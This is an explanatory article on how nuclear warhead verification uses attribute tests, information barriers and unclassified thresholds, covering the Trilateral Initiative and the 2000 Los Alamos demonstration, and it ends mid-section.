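# Choosing unclassified thresholds for verifying nuclear warheads, and the same problem in verifying claims about AI

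## Why inspectors are shown a yes or no instead of a measurement

Nuclear warhead verification means confirming that an object is the warhead or warhead component its owner declares it to be. A state that has promised to dismantle a thousand warheads could hand over dummies and keep the real ones, so a treaty that limits warheads needs a way to tell the two apart. The *host* owns the item and must protect its secrets while convincing the *inspector*, which some sources call the "monitoring party", that the declaration is true.

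Treaties have so far avoided the task. US–Russian agreements limited missiles, submarines and bombers, and counted warheads only through the vehicles that carried them (Göttsche and Kirchner, *Measurement Techniques for Warhead Authentication with Attributes*, 2014). That approach misses warheads in storage. It also leaves shorter-range ("non-strategic") weapons outside formal verification, a gap that *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025) proposes to fill. New START, the last of these treaties, has expired, so even the indirect counting no longer has a legal basis. In a speech on 6 February 2026, Thomas DiNanno, the US under secretary for arms control, treated the expiry as a reason to move beyond older arms control concepts, according to the summary in the Center for Global Security Research's *Annotated Bibliography* (2026). A successor that limited every warhead, deployed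 or stored, would require inspectors to examine individual weapons.

### What a detector would give away

The obvious way to examine a sealed container is to measure the radiation that comes out of it. The main item of interest is the *pit*, the core of a warhead's first stage, which contains plutonium. Plutonium is usually a mixture of isotopes, variants of the element that differ in atomic weight. Weapon designers want plutonium-239, but plutonium-240 also builds up the longer fuel stays in a reactor. Its nuclei split spontaneously and release stray neutrons, which cause problems in a bomb. The *isotopic ratio* is the amount of plutonium-240 divided by the amount of plutonium-239. One weapons-grade sample that Göttsche and Kirchner describe held 95.4 percent plutonium-239 and 4.5 percent plutonium-240, a ratio of about 0.05. Plutonium from power reactors has a much higher ratio.

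A gamma-ray spectrometer sorts the photons leaving an object by energy. Each isotope emits photons at its own set of energies, called lines. Weapons-grade plutonium and its decay products have more than 2,100 lines, according to the *Interim Technical Report on Radiation Signatures for Monitoring Nuclear-Warhead Dismantlement*, which three US weapons laboratories released after the 1997 Helsinki summit. Lines close together in energy give the isotopic ratio almost regardless of the material between the object and the detector, because a container weakens them about equally. For example, plutonium-240 has a line at 642.4 keV (kiloelectronvolts, a unit of photon energy), between plutonium-239 lines at 640.0 and 645.9 keV.

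A material absorbs lines unequally when they are far apart in energy. According to Göttsche and Kirchner's figures, one millimetre of lead stops about 90 percent of photons at 150 keV but only about 12 percent at 600 keV. An analyst who knows the expected relative strength of two such lines can therefore estimate the thickness of whatever lies between the plutonium and the detector. The laboratories' report notes that the spectrum depends on the thickness and type of every material the radiation crosses, including non-radioactive ones. Plutonium also absorbs its own radiation. Just 2.4 millimetres of the metal absorbs half the photons at 600 keV, so most of what reaches the detector comes from near the surface. The strength of the signal therefore carries information about the item's projected surface area or its minimum mass (Glaser and Göttsche 2016, *Low-resolution Gamma-ray Spectrometry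 for an Information Barrier*).

Neutron counts provide much of the remaining information. Some neutrons from spontaneous fission cause further fissions before they escape, and how many do so depends on the type, amount and geometry of the fissile material. A neutron multiplicity counter records how often neutrons arrive in pairs and triples, which lets an analyst separate the spontaneous fissions from the ones they caused. With the isotopic ratio from the gamma-ray spectrum, the analyst can then calculate the total mass of plutonium.

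So two ordinary instruments would reveal composition, mass, and much about shape and surroundings. In a policy brief for the Toda Peace Institute, Thomas Shea, a former official of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), gives nearly the same list of secret properties: shape, dimensions, physical form, and chemical or isotopic composition.

British experiments support the worry. In the early 2000s the UK's Atomic Weapons Establishment measured radiation from its own warheads, including the retired Chevaline and the Trident warhead then in service. *Verifying Warhead Dismantlement* (Cliff, Elbahtimy and Persbo, 2010) reports that staff could in some cases estimate the mass of fissile material and some of its geometry, and that they thought it might be possible to reverse-engineer design information from the raw data. An outsider might extract less than these cleared specialists, who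 were studying their own country's weapons, but no host would want to take that risk.

Some radiation measurements are less dangerous than this. In *Gamma-Ray Measurements of a Soviet Cruise-Missile Warhead*, Fetter, Cochran and colleagues (1990) describe pointing a portable germanium detector at a launch tube on the Soviet cruiser *Slava*. They found uranium-235 and plutonium-239, and judged that such an inspection does not reveal detailed information about the warhead's design. But they were checking only whether the two isotopes were present. An inspector who also wants to know the grade and quantity of the plutonium needs a closer and more exact measurement, which also reveals design information.

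### Why neither side may look

Even a host that trusts its inspectors cannot show them measurements that reveal a warhead's design. Article I of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty obliges the nuclear-weapon states "not in any way to assist, encourage, or induce" any other state to make or acquire nuclear weapons, as quoted in Mayhew's *Verification Is Possible* (2021). Under Article II, states without nuclear weapons undertake not to seek or receive such help. Göttsche and Kirchner conclude that inspectors, too, have an interest in not learning too much. A Norwegian inspector who learned the dimensions of a British pit could put both governments in breach. According to Shea's *The Trilateral Initiative* (2008), the duty under Article I logically extends to international bodies such as the IAEA, which draws its staff from many countries.

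When both parties already have nuclear weapons, national secrecy law limits what inspectors can see, rather than the clause about assisting other states. The United States treats nuclear weapons information as *Restricted Data*, which is secret until the government formally declassifies it. A US Department of Energy study of 1996–97 concluded that letting Russian inspectors watch a dismantlement directly would expose Restricted Data, and that the two governments would first need a special agreement to exchange it. Cliff and colleagues recount that US rules classified even the dates and times at which weapons moved outside protected areas. There is also a military reason for secrecy, because a rival who knows how a warhead is built may learn how to defeat it.

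### Attributes, templates and the information barrier

Engineers have responded by having a machine take the full measurement and show the inspector only a yes or no. They have developed two main ways for the machine to decide between them.

An *attribute* is a property that an item either has or lacks. Some attributes are simply whether something is present, such as plutonium in the container. Others depend on a *threshold*, a number that the machine compares with the hidden measurement. For example, an item passes if its plutonium mass exceeds the threshold. The inspector learns the threshold and the result but not the mass. The method works on a single item and needs no stored secret data. However, anything with the right properties passes, even if it isn't a warhead, and the method can't distinguish one type of warhead from another.

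A *template* is a stored radiation signature of a reference item. The machine compares each new item with it and reports a match or a mismatch, without anyone having to state the mass or the isotopic ratio. Glaser, Barak and colleagues (2020) report in *Physical Public Templates for Nuclear Warhead Verification* that staff at Pantex, the US plant that assembles and dismantles warheads, have used such a system since 1994 to confirm the identity of plutonium pits in containers. Yan and Glaser report in *The Challenge of Nuclear Warhead Verification For Arms Control and Disarmament* that specialists generally consider templates harder to cheat than attributes. However, the inspector must have good reason to believe the reference item was genuine, and somebody must guard the template, which contains design secrets, for as long as the inspections last.

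Both methods need an *information barrier*, which consists of the hardware, software and procedures that hide the measurement and release only the agreed answer. *Attribute Verification Systems with Information Barriers for Classified Forms of Plutonium* (Langner, Hsue and colleagues, 2001) describes the barrier as protecting the data from the inspector, and the instruments and computers from the host. The host worries that the data will leak, and the inspector worries that the machine will show a green light whatever is in the container.

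### The Trilateral Initiative, 1996–2002

The longest attempt to turn these ideas into an inspection system began after the Cold War, when the United States and Russia had more plutonium and highly enriched uranium than their weapons programmes needed. Both presidents had promised to open some of this surplus to the IAEA. The agency's normal inspections, called safeguards, were unsuitable because they are meant to stop states without nuclear weapons from diverting civil material, and inspectors measure that material without restriction. The United States had put 10 tonnes of highly enriched uranium and 2 tonnes of plutonium under voluntary safeguards in 1993, but Shea notes that it could have withdrawn the material at will.

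On 17 September 1996 the Russian atomic energy minister, the US energy secretary and the head of the IAEA launched the Trilateral Initiative to develop a better approach. At the same meeting they set up a joint working group to study the technical, legal and financial sides of verification, according to a 1997 press statement reprinted that year in Disarmament Diplomacy's *Progress Report on IAEA-US-Russia Trilateral Initiative*. The first sites considered were a storage facility at Mayak in Russia and one or more in the United States. A state would choose what material to submit, but could not later take it back for weapons.

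The parties to the Initiative, the most elaborate precedent for warhead verification, considered how much the inspectors should try to prove. The options ranged from accepting only material already stripped of its secrets to following warheads from the moment they left their missiles. The parties agreed that the IAEA would accept plutonium in secret forms but would not try to establish that those forms were warheads or parts of warheads. According to Shea, who ran the IAEA's office for the Initiative throughout, confirming actual warheads would have raised far greater security concerns, as well as the difficulty of authenticating templates.

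The working group first looked for a measurement harmless enough to show inspectors in full, but found none, so it turned to checking attributes behind an information barrier. The three parties agreed on these attributes: plutonium is present, its ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 is below 0.1, and its mass exceeds a minimum that they would set for each facility. The ratio suited both arsenals because US and Russian weapons plutonium contains at least ten times as much plutonium-239 as plutonium-240. Shea concedes that the IAEA would learn far less from these yes-or-no answers than from its routine plutonium inspections, but the parties accepted them as sufficient.

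By November 2001 the two governments were close to a model agreement, but ten months later they stopped. A joint statement of 16 September 2002, printed in Disarmament Diplomacy's *HEU Removed from Serbia as Nuclear Terrorism Fears Remain High* (2002), declared the working group's task fulfilled and instructed the experts to begin talks on further cooperation without delay. Those talks came to nothing. Shea later wrote in a conference abstract that the new administrations "decided to end the effort, call it a success, and walk away".

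Mayhew attributes the outcome mainly to unlucky timing, arguing that political will ran out before the work was complete and that more time could probably have resolved the open questions about equipment, cost and irreversibility. Considerable evidence supports this. The Bush administration rejected the disarmament agenda that had endorsed the Initiative, Russia's representative at the IAEA could not get Moscow's permission to negotiate, and a separate agreement of 2000, under which each country would dispose of 34 tonnes of weapons plutonium, had drawn attention away.

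Timing is only part of the explanation. Cliff and colleagues report that the United States wanted to submit whole pits, while Russia wanted to melt its pits into two-kilogram balls first. A ball has no secret shape, so a country that submits balls has much less need of an elaborate barrier than one that submits pits. Yan and Glaser write that Russia eventually chose to store only unclassified forms at Mayak. The parties also had not settled how an inspector could know that nobody had tampered with the equipment. In its final report, the working group found "no technical problem" that would prevent the IAEA from carrying out the mission, but the group was judging its own work, and the full report was still confidential when Cliff and colleagues wrote in 2010.

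The technical work outlived the diplomacy, and some of it had begun outside the Initiative.

| Year | Work |
|---|---|
| 1999 | US specialists show a first prototype with an information barrier at a Trilateral workshop in Los Alamos |
| 2000 | US laboratories demonstrate a system that tests six attributes to Russian officials, also at Los Alamos |
| 2005–2008 | US laboratories build a new attribute system from commercial parts, some of them chosen at random to make tampering harder |
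| 2007 | The UK and Norway begin the first joint verification project between a state with nuclear weapons and one without |
| 2009 | Russian scientists demonstrate the system designed for the Trilateral Initiative to a US and Russian audience at Sarov, using plutonium reference materials |

These were research projects and demonstrations, and the cooperation behind them has since dwindled. Russia suspended the plutonium disposition agreement in 2016, and Mayhew wrote in 2021 that exchanges between US and Russian laboratories had almost disappeared.

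### The question a barrier leaves open

Even if an information barrier works perfectly and shows the inspector only a green or red light, the parties must agree before the first measurement on what the light means. If the host agrees to a mass threshold a few grams below the true mass of its pits, every green light gives the inspector a lower bound almost as good as the secret itself. If the threshold is one gram, a green light reveals almost nothing, but a dummy containing a gram of plutonium would also turn the light green. The parties have to choose a property to measure and a threshold between these extremes, and only the host, whom the inspector has no reason to trust, knows which thresholds would reveal too much. An AI developer that wants to prove a claim about a model without exposing the model faces the same kind of choice.

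## How a property is chosen for the test

Before two governments can bargain over a threshold, they have to agree on which properties the machine will test. *Attributes and Thresholds in Measurements for Transparency Initiatives* (Johnson, 2000) explains how specialists at the US weapons laboratories chose them. Johnson wrote it at Los Alamos in July 2000, a month before the specialists tried their system on a real weapon component. He compared their approach to the saying that whatever looks, walks and quacks like a duck counts as a duck. No single attribute proves that a container holds a weapon component, so the inspector has to draw confidence from several together.

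### Four requirements

According to Johnson, an attribute should be relevant, measurable, negotiable and limited.

A relevant attribute helps separate the items an agreement covers from those it excludes, even if imperfectly. For example, finding plutonium in a container does not prove that it holds a warhead, because civil stores also hold plutonium, but testing for plutonium does rule out a dummy made of lead or steel.

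A measurable property must yield a number that a computer can compare with a threshold, and instruments must be able to obtain that number in a working facility within a reasonable time. A draft US specification required the system to detect plutonium-239 with at least 99.9 percent confidence, determine the isotopic ratio to within 5 percent, and measure the mass to within 10 percent nine times out of ten (Kouzes and Geelhood, 2000, *Methods for Attribute Measurement and Alternatives to Multiplicity Counting*).

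A property must also be negotiable, meaning that the two governments can discuss it without revealing secrets. Often only the property's value is secret. Every plutonium pit has a mass, so governments can discuss a mass test without revealing how heavy their pits are. But sometimes the property's existence is secret too. If a country's pits contained a material it had never disclosed, its negotiators could not propose a test for that material, and if the other side proposed one, they could hardly discuss it without giving something away. Johnson judges such a discussion difficult, if not impossible. This requirement works against relevance, because the features that would best distinguish a warhead from an imitation may be ones the host cannot mention. The remaining properties are mostly public knowledge, so a cheat knows them too.

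Finally, the equipment should gather little beyond what the attribute needs, so that less can leak if the information barrier fails. A gamma-ray detector can record plutonium's whole spectrum, but the US system took the isotopic ratio from a narrow band between 630 and 670 keV. This band carries information about only two plutonium isotopes (MacArthur, Fillmore and colleagues, 2001, *Technical Statement of Work for the Attribute Measurement System with Information Barrier*).

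### The demonstration of August 2000

The laboratories applied their list of attributes in the Fissile Material Transparency Technology Demonstration. The United States was supporting construction of the store at Mayak, where Russia planned to keep up to 34 tons of weapons-grade plutonium, and Congress had asked for assurances that the plutonium came from dismantled weapons. But Russia classified the mass and isotopic composition of its plutonium. *The Fissile Material Transparency Technology Demonstration (FMTTD)* (2001), by Avens, Doyle and Mullen, describes how the laboratories therefore put the detectors and computers behind an information barrier. To persuade Russian officials that such a system could protect their secrets, the Americans first used it on a pit from a US nuclear weapon.

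*Review of Prior U.S. Attribute Measurement Systems* (White, 2012) gives the project two aims. The laboratories wanted to show a Russian delegation that the system could examine a classified component without revealing classified information, and to convince the delegation that an inspecting country could check for itself that the system worked properly.

The event ran from 14 to 17 August at Los Alamos, and the delegation watched the demonstration on the 16th. After the first visitors arrived, the operators started the system, recorded the background radiation and calibrated the detectors. They then measured two unclassified items in open mode, which shows visitors the data. One was a lopsided array of plutonium metal plates with a high share of plutonium-240, and the other was 1.5 kilograms of plutonium oxide. Next they switched to secure mode, which shows visitors only red and green lights,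 and measured the pit.

The Russians then chose one of the unclassified items, the oxide, and the operators measured it again, this time in secure mode, to show that the answers stayed the same. Afterwards the operators showed that the system shut down if anyone tried to breach the barrier. They then turned the system off and invited the visitors to examine the equipment.

Three detectors measured the six attributes, following a plan in *Proposed Attribute Measurement System (AMS) with Information Barrier For the Mayak/PPIA Demonstration* (MacArthur, 1999). A medium-sized germanium detector recorded the gamma rays that indicate plutonium's presence, isotopic ratio and age. A larger one was used to check for a sign of oxide at higher energies. A neutron multiplicity counter measured the mass and symmetry and provided a second sign of oxide. Kouzes and Geelhood thought that a germanium detector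 alone could measure all six attributes, though it would give only a minimum estimate of the mass.

| Attribute | What the system measured | What counted as a pass |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium present | Gamma-ray lines characteristic of plutonium | The lines stand out by at least five standard deviations |
| Weapons-grade ratio | Plutonium-240 divided by plutonium-239 | Below 0.1 |
| Mass | Neutrons that arrive together, combined with the isotopic ratio | Above 500 grams |
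| Age | Americium, which builds up as plutonium decays | Chemically separated before 1 January 1997 |
| Oxide absent | Neutrons that arrive singly, and a gamma-ray line at 871 keV | At least one of the two signs of oxide is missing |
| Symmetry | Neutron counts in eight segments around the item | No segment differs from the average by more than 15 percent |

The pit passed all six tests in about an hour. US security officials had certified the system for use on a real component, which was what the laboratories most needed to show. But one pit and two unclassified items are too few to establish how well the six attributes exclude other kinds of plutonium, so an inspector would have had to rely on the reasoning behind the choice of attributes.

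### From an intact component to six attributes

Johnson assumes, for the sake of argument, that the piece of plutonium in the container was once a weapon component and is still intact. He then lists the properties such a piece must have. It contains a fairly large amount of plutonium, which is weapons-grade and in the form of metal, not oxide. It has a definite shape, unlike scrap. It is also old, because a US–Russian agreement keeps plutonium produced since the beginning of 1997 out of weapons. These five properties and the presence of plutonium are the six attributes.

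Other plutonium shares some of these properties. Johnson's example is the output of a planned US plant that would take pits apart and convert their plutonium to other forms. This material would be weapons-grade, plentiful and old, and some of it might still be metal. Only its shape would reliably distinguish it from an intact pit. The same comparison can be made for other materials, all of which contain plutonium:

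| Material | Weapons-grade ratio | More than 500 grams | Old | Not oxide | Symmetrical |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact pit | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Metal from dismantled pits | Yes | Depends on amount | Yes | Yes | Depends on new shape |
| Oxide made from pits | Yes | Depends on amount | Yes | No | Depends on packing |
| Scrap from weapons production | Yes | Depends on amount | Usually | Varies | Usually not |
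| Plutonium from power reactors | No | Depends on amount | Varies | Usually oxide | Depends on packing |

The isotopic ratio screens out power-reactor plutonium, and the oxide test is meant to screen out powders. But only shape distinguishes an intact pit from metal melted down from one, and shape is among the properties a host most wants to hide, so the laboratories compromised on a symmetry attribute.

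The neutron counter surrounded the item with eight segments, and the system compared each segment's count with the average of all eight. The item failed if any count differed from the average by more than 15 percent. This test would reject material heaped on one side of the container but accept a piece that was the same all the way round. MacArthur notes that the test covers only two dimensions, so it does not show how the item's shape changes from top to bottom.

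That protects the design, but it also makes the test weak. A ball, a solid cylinder and a hollow shell would all give even counts if placed in the middle of the counter. A pass is therefore evidence that the material isn't loose or scattered, but it doesn't confirm that the item has the shape of a pit. Even this test required the United States to reveal to the Russians that its component was roughly symmetrical.

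### Why the laboratories dropped gallium

Gallium seemed a promising addition to the list. Weapon makers add it to plutonium to stabilise the plutonium's crystal structure, and the United States does not treat that fact as secret, so a test for gallium would have been negotiable. It would also have been relevant, because it could have helped to distinguish weapon plutonium from plutonium that had never been in a weapon.

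Gallium was hard to measure because ordinary gallium is not radioactive and so emits no gamma rays. The specialists hoped that radiation from the surrounding plutonium would make it emit some. A gallium nucleus that captures a neutron emits gamma rays, and may become gallium-70 or gallium-72, which emit more when they decay. A neutron can also bounce off the nucleus and leave it with extra energy, which the nucleus releases as a gamma ray.

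The team looked for all these signs in spectra from unclassified pieces of plutonium that they knew contained gallium. They could not identify any of the signs unambiguously, and abandoned the attribute. A machine that cannot find gallium in a sample known to contain it would also reject genuine pits. Johnson's conclusion applies only to the equipment used in the demonstration, and he does not rule out that another instrument might succeed.

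### From "metal present" to "oxide absent"

The laboratories kept the distinction between metal and oxide but had to change what they claimed to measure. Johnson explains that no radiation measurement directly proves that a piece of plutonium of unknown shape is metal. Instruments can only look for evidence of oxide. Whiteson and MacArthur (1999), in *Fissile Material Transparency Technology Demonstration Attribute Measurement System with Information Barrier*, therefore listed the attribute as "presence of oxide". By the time of the demonstration, it had become "absence of oxide", so that a green light always meant that the item was as the host had declared. An item that passes this test is not necessarily metal, because plutonium in some other chemical compound may also pass.

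The first sign of oxide comes from neutrons. Plutonium emits alpha particles, and one that strikes a light nucleus such as oxygen can knock out a single neutron, whereas a fission usually releases several at once. The multiplicity counter can therefore estimate alpha, the ratio of neutrons from these collisions to neutrons from spontaneous fission. Alpha is close to zero for clean metal, and the system took a value above 0.5 as a sign of oxide. Impurities, moisture and grain size all affect the value for real oxide, so the team chose 0.5 after measuring samples of both oxide and metal.

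The second sign is the gamma-ray line at 871 keV. Johnson gives the threshold for detecting this line as five standard deviations, where a standard deviation is the typical size of the random fluctuations in a count. The system that the Russians saw used three. The laboratories may have changed the figure in the last few weeks. MacArthur and colleagues confirm that the threshold was five for the lines that showed plutonium was present. The lower threshold made the system more likely to register the oxide line.

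The system classed an item as oxide only if it found both signs. Light impurities in contact with plutonium metal can also raise alpha, so a test that used neutrons alone might have rejected a genuine pit. The drawback is that oxide showing only one sign would pass.

That weakness mattered more because of a discovery about the gamma-ray line, which specialists had believed came from oxygen. Five months before the demonstration, Peurrung, Arthur and colleagues (2000) showed in *Origin of The 871-keV Gamma Ray and the "Oxide" Attribute* that it comes from nitrogen. In one experiment, they dissolved americium, which also emits alpha particles, in hydrochloric acid. They detected no line, although the water in the solution contained plenty of oxygen. The line appeared when they added nitric acid, which contains nitrogen. They calculated that oxygen could account for at most a tenth of the line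 they had measured from purified plutonium oxide. They repeated the conclusion the next year in a journal article, *The 871keV gamma ray from 17O and the identification of plutonium oxide*.

Many oxide samples show the line, because some nitrogen usually accompanies them. The line is therefore still good evidence that an item is not metal, but its absence is poor evidence that an item is metal, since oxide doesn't always produce it. Peurrung and colleagues suggested renaming the attribute "presence of nitrogen". Johnson accepted nitrogen as one source of the line but still listed oxygen as another, and Kouzes and Geelhood called measuring the oxide attribute an open issue. The laboratories used the two-part test anyway. This did little harm in a demonstration with a genuine pit, but a dishonest host could have exploited it in an inspection.

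Instruments that do not rely on radiation might do better. *Composite Signatures of Nuclear and Non-Nuclear Technologies for Weapons Material* (Kouzes and Geelhood, 2002) describes placing an item in an electromagnetic coil and measuring how the coil's electrical response changes, which can distinguish metal from oxide. But the coil also responds to shape and could tell a sphere from a cylinder inside a closed container, so a host would probably want that measurement behind a barrier too.

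### Shorter lists for other claims

Whether an attribute is relevant depends on what the host has declared. The Trilateral Initiative did not try to establish that an item was a warhead component, so it could manage with a shorter list than the Los Alamos demonstration. Nicholas, Johnson and colleagues (1998), in *Instrument Recommendations for Trilateral Initiative Attribute Verification Measurement Technologies*, describe how the parties arrived at it. At a workshop in California in December 1997, specialists from the United States, Russia and the IAEA outlined four declarations that a host might make, each stronger than the one before:

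- the number of containers
- the number that contain plutonium
- the number that contain plutonium of weapons origin
- the number that contain more than an agreed mass of such plutonium

The following March, at Obninsk in Russia, the specialists settled on three attributes: presence, grade and mass. Together, these roughly match the strongest of the declarations. The specialists left open the possibility of adding others later.

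The demonstration of 2000 added tests for age, absence of oxide and symmetry. These would have added little to a declaration about grade and quantity, but they change what can pass. A container of weapons-grade oxide or scrap would pass the Trilateral Initiative's tests if it held enough plutonium. In the demonstration's system, the oxide test should reject the oxide, and the symmetry test should reject the scrap.

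Familiarity also influenced the choice of measurements. The US team assessed techniques against eighteen criteria, including cost, portability, resistance to deception and whether Russian specialists already knew and accepted the technology. At the California workshop, the Russians remarked that the preliminary American selection contained only American technologies. The Americans offered to examine Russian proposals, but the Russians preferred to wait for the workshop they were planning to host.

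Later US designs used other combinations. In June 2001, MacArthur and colleagues adapted the demonstration system for use at Mayak and reduced the six attributes to four. They left out age and symmetry, and kept presence, isotopic ratio, mass and what they again described as the presence of metal. The system that the laboratories built between 2005 and 2008 tested isotopic ratio, mass and age, according to White.

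They could do so because they knew more about what the containers would hold. Their design assumes two plutonium spheres of two kilograms each, which matches the balls into which Russia wanted to melt its pits. Neutrons cause more fissions in dense metal than in loose powder, so metal multiplies them more. Once the amount and shape of the plutonium are fixed, a multiplication above 3 indicates metal.

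The design combines the multiplication threshold of 3 with alpha and with a comparison of neutron counts in the counter's inner and outer rings, which depends on neutron energy. The eight possible combinations give conclusions ranging from "metal" through "likely non-metal" to "indeterminate". Multiplication has the most influence, since every combination with a value below 3 points towards something other than solid metal. But the threshold of 3 is valid only for the two spheres, and a host that stored its plutonium in another shape would need a different one.

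## How the number is set without using a secret

Once the parties agree on a property, they still need a threshold. The host cannot set it just below the mass of its lightest pit, because the inspector sees the threshold and would learn the secret before anyone took a measurement.

Some thresholds can be set using only physics and statistics. Johnson points out that a plutonium component must contain plutonium, so the test for its presence required no other fact about warheads. The team chose three gamma-ray lines that any large piece of plutonium emits strongly, near 345, 645 and 658 keV, and required all three to stand out clearly from random fluctuations. Johnson found most of the other thresholds much harder to define, partly because secrecy rules restricted the choice. Mass, isotopic ratio and age all describe the material in a country's real weapons, so each needed a threshold that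 the host could safely make public.

### A published floor for plutonium mass

The 500-gram threshold used in August 2000 is based on one fact that the US government had declassified the year before. The Department of Energy, which controls the secrecy of US nuclear weapons information, publishes a list of the facts it has declassified, *Restricted Data Declassification Decisions 1946 to the Present* (2001). One entry is the fact that every US weapon pit containing plutonium contains at least 500 grams of it, "no elaboration". Its reference number is 99-4 because it was part of the fourth declassification action of 1999.

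The department did not publish its reasons. The timing fits the needs of the attribute systems, because US specialists showed their first prototype at a Trilateral workshop in June 1999 and were already planning the demonstration for Russian officials. But the entry mentions neither project.

A number like this is a *floor*, a value that public sources show every genuine item reaches or exceeds. Suppose a Russian inspector sees a green light for a real US pit at a threshold of 500 grams. The inspector learns that the container holds at least 500 grams of plutonium, but nothing new about the design of US pits, because the list already gave that lower limit for all of them.

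The wording of the entry limits what it discloses. It covers only pits "that contain plutonium", so it leaves open whether some US pits contain none. The phrase "no elaboration" means that officials may not add which weapon has the lightest pit, or how far above 500 grams it is. The entry would be true whether the lightest pit held slightly more than 500 grams or many times as much. A floor therefore doesn't have to be the true minimum, and setting it lower protects the host better.

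The department has released other loose limits in the same way. In 1998 it declassified the statement that the "interval time" of a staged weapon, in which one explosion sets off another, lies between 0.001 and 100 microseconds. The upper limit is 100,000 times the lower one, so the range would be little help to anyone trying to copy the weapon.

### Who decides that a fact is public

The physicists who built the demonstration system had no authority to release the 500-gram figure. Under the Atomic Energy Act, information about the design of nuclear weapons is Restricted Data from the moment it exists. Officials call it "born classified", according to the Department of Energy's *Report of the Fundamental Classification Policy Review Group* (1997). Restricted Data has no date or event after which it can become public, although officials try to set one when they classify other national security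 information.

An authorised official can release Restricted Data only after finding that publication poses no "undue risk to the common defense and security". The Department of Energy's *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018), which replaced a 1997 rule, sets out the current procedure. The director of the Office of Classification determines whether new information is Restricted Data, and the associate under secretary for environment, health, safety and security can declassify it.

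Anyone, including a member of the public, may propose a fact for release. People with access to secrets must send their proposals by secure means, since a proposal to declassify a number usually contains the number. A weapons laboratory can ask for a threshold to be declassified and explain what its instruments could do with it, but it can't approve its own request.

Declassifying a floor for one instrument and one treaty partner also makes it available to every other government. The Department of Energy distinguishes between information and the documents that contain it, so once the department releases a fact, that fact is eligible for publication wherever it appears. The Federation of American Scientists' *Nuclear Weapon Declassification Decisions, 2011-2015* explains that reviewers no longer have to black the fact out of old documents and that authors may use it freely in new ones. For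 example, the department declassified the size of the US plutonium stock in December 2011, and could then publish a full history of that stock the following June.

Such decisions are rare and narrow. The department made only twenty between April 2011 and March 2015. One made public the size of the total thorium stock at the department's sites, and another the existence of neutron generators with an unlimited life. A treaty that needed a separate floor for every type of warhead component would require far more of these decisions than the department usually makes.

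### Why 4 or 6 kilograms cannot serve as a floor

The department has also released mass figures much larger than 500 grams. A test based on one of them would be harder to cheat, so it matters what each statement covers.

| Year of release | Statement | What it establishes about real US weapons |
|---|---|---|
| 1993 | About 6 kilograms of plutonium is hypothetically enough for one nuclear device | Nothing |
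| 1994 | 4 kilograms of plutonium or uranium-233 is hypothetically enough for one device | Nothing |
| 1999 | Every US pit that contains plutonium contains at least 500 grams | A lower limit for all of them |
| 2000 | The Trinity test device and the Fat Man bomb each contained about 6 kilograms of plutonium | The mass in two designs from 1945 |
| 2014 | 52.5 kilograms of uranium-235 is enough for a gun-assembled weapon, which fires one piece of uranium into another | Nothing |

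A threshold for plutonium mass is safe for the host if the public already knows that every pit the host will submit contains more plutonium than the threshold. Only the 1999 statement gives a lower bound that holds for every pit.

The statement about 4 kilograms concerns what is physically possible. It doesn't imply that any US weapon contains 4 kilograms, or that none contains less. To prevent that reading, the Department of Energy added a note to the entry stating that the average mass in US weapons and the mass in any specific type remain classified. If a machine used 4 kilograms as its threshold, each light would show whether a particular pit held more or less than that, revealing part of the classified information. A genuine pit with less plutonium would also fail, making the host appear to be cheating.

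The figure for Trinity and Fat Man has a different defect. It describes real weapons, but only two designs from 1945, and it sets no limit on anything built since.

The 1997 review group drew a distinction that helps explain why a government would publish how much plutonium is enough for a bomb but hide how much its own bombs contain. Skilled outsiders can discover scientific facts for themselves, so secrecy only delays them. An adversary can learn human decisions, such as military plans, only through spying or a leak. Technical information, which concerns ways of making things, lies somewhere in between. The group did not apply this distinction to plutonium masses in the public part of its report, but it fits them well. A competent foreign laboratory could calculate how little plutonium will explode, but not how much American designers chose to put in a particular warhead.

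In 1998 the department also declassified indirect estimates, based on production rates, of the mass of material in weapons. Researchers may therefore publish such estimates, but these can't supply a floor either, because an estimate may be wrong, and even an accurate average would not show how light the lightest pit is.

### A ratio that avoids a definition

The threshold for the isotopic ratio was diplomatically difficult to set. The United States had an unclassified definition of weapons-grade plutonium, and Johnson writes that the demonstration system could have referred to it. But Russian weapons plutonium need not have the same composition, and Russia considered its own definition sensitive. Testing against the Russian definition would have meant building it into the machine, while using the American one would have raised the question of how the two differed and might have made Russia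 less willing to accept the system later.

The team therefore chose 0.1, which neither definition used. Johnson says the team chose it out of respect for Russian sensitivities and that classification concerns dictated the value.

The threshold of 0.1 also works technically, because it is far from the ratios of both kinds of plutonium the test must separate. Johnson puts reactor-grade plutonium at a ratio of about 0.25, and the weapons-grade sample described by Göttsche and Kirchner had a ratio of about 0.05. The system measured weak gamma rays, so measuring the ratio to within 1 percent would have taken too long, and the team had to accept errors of perhaps 10 percent. An error of that size could make 0.05 look like 0.055, or 0.25 look like 0.225, and both readings are still far from 0.1. The machine would put a sample on the wrong side of the threshold only if it read double the true ratio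 for the weapons-grade sample, or 60 percent too low for the reactor-grade plutonium.

A threshold nearer to either material would not have had this margin. At 0.055, a genuine item with a ratio of 0.05 would fail whenever the reading was more than 10 percent too high. The inspector would also have learned much more about the weapons plutonium from that threshold. In this case, a number in the wide gap between the two materials suited both the host, who wanted secrecy, and the engineer, who wanted a reliable answer.

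The number was chosen to avoid using one country's definition, but it soon became part of a definition that both countries signed. In 2000, the two governments needed to specify what kind of plutonium they were promising to dispose of. Article I of their *Agreement Concerning the Management and Disposition of Plutonium* defines weapon-grade plutonium as having a ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 "of no more than 0.10". The number also became something close to a published limit for Russian material, since Russia was declaring that the 34 tons it had withdrawn from its weapons programme were at or below 0.10.

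The same agreement let each country hide the exact ratio by mixing its weapons plutonium with other plutonium, up to 12 percent of the weapons plutonium's mass. The governments listed protecting classified information among their reasons for allowing this. An inspector who measured the mixture could not work out the original composition without knowing what had been added.

The mixture itself still had to meet the 0.10 limit, but it could easily do so. For example, adding 12 grams of plutonium with a ratio of 0.25 to 100 grams with a ratio of 0.05 raises the ratio only to about 0.07, if both contain only the two isotopes.

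The treaty behind the definition has since collapsed, and the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Plutonium Archives* lists a Russian law of 27 October 2025 denouncing it. Russia can't take back what it disclosed by accepting the definition, even if it withdraws from the obligation to dispose of the plutonium.

### A date taken from an agreement

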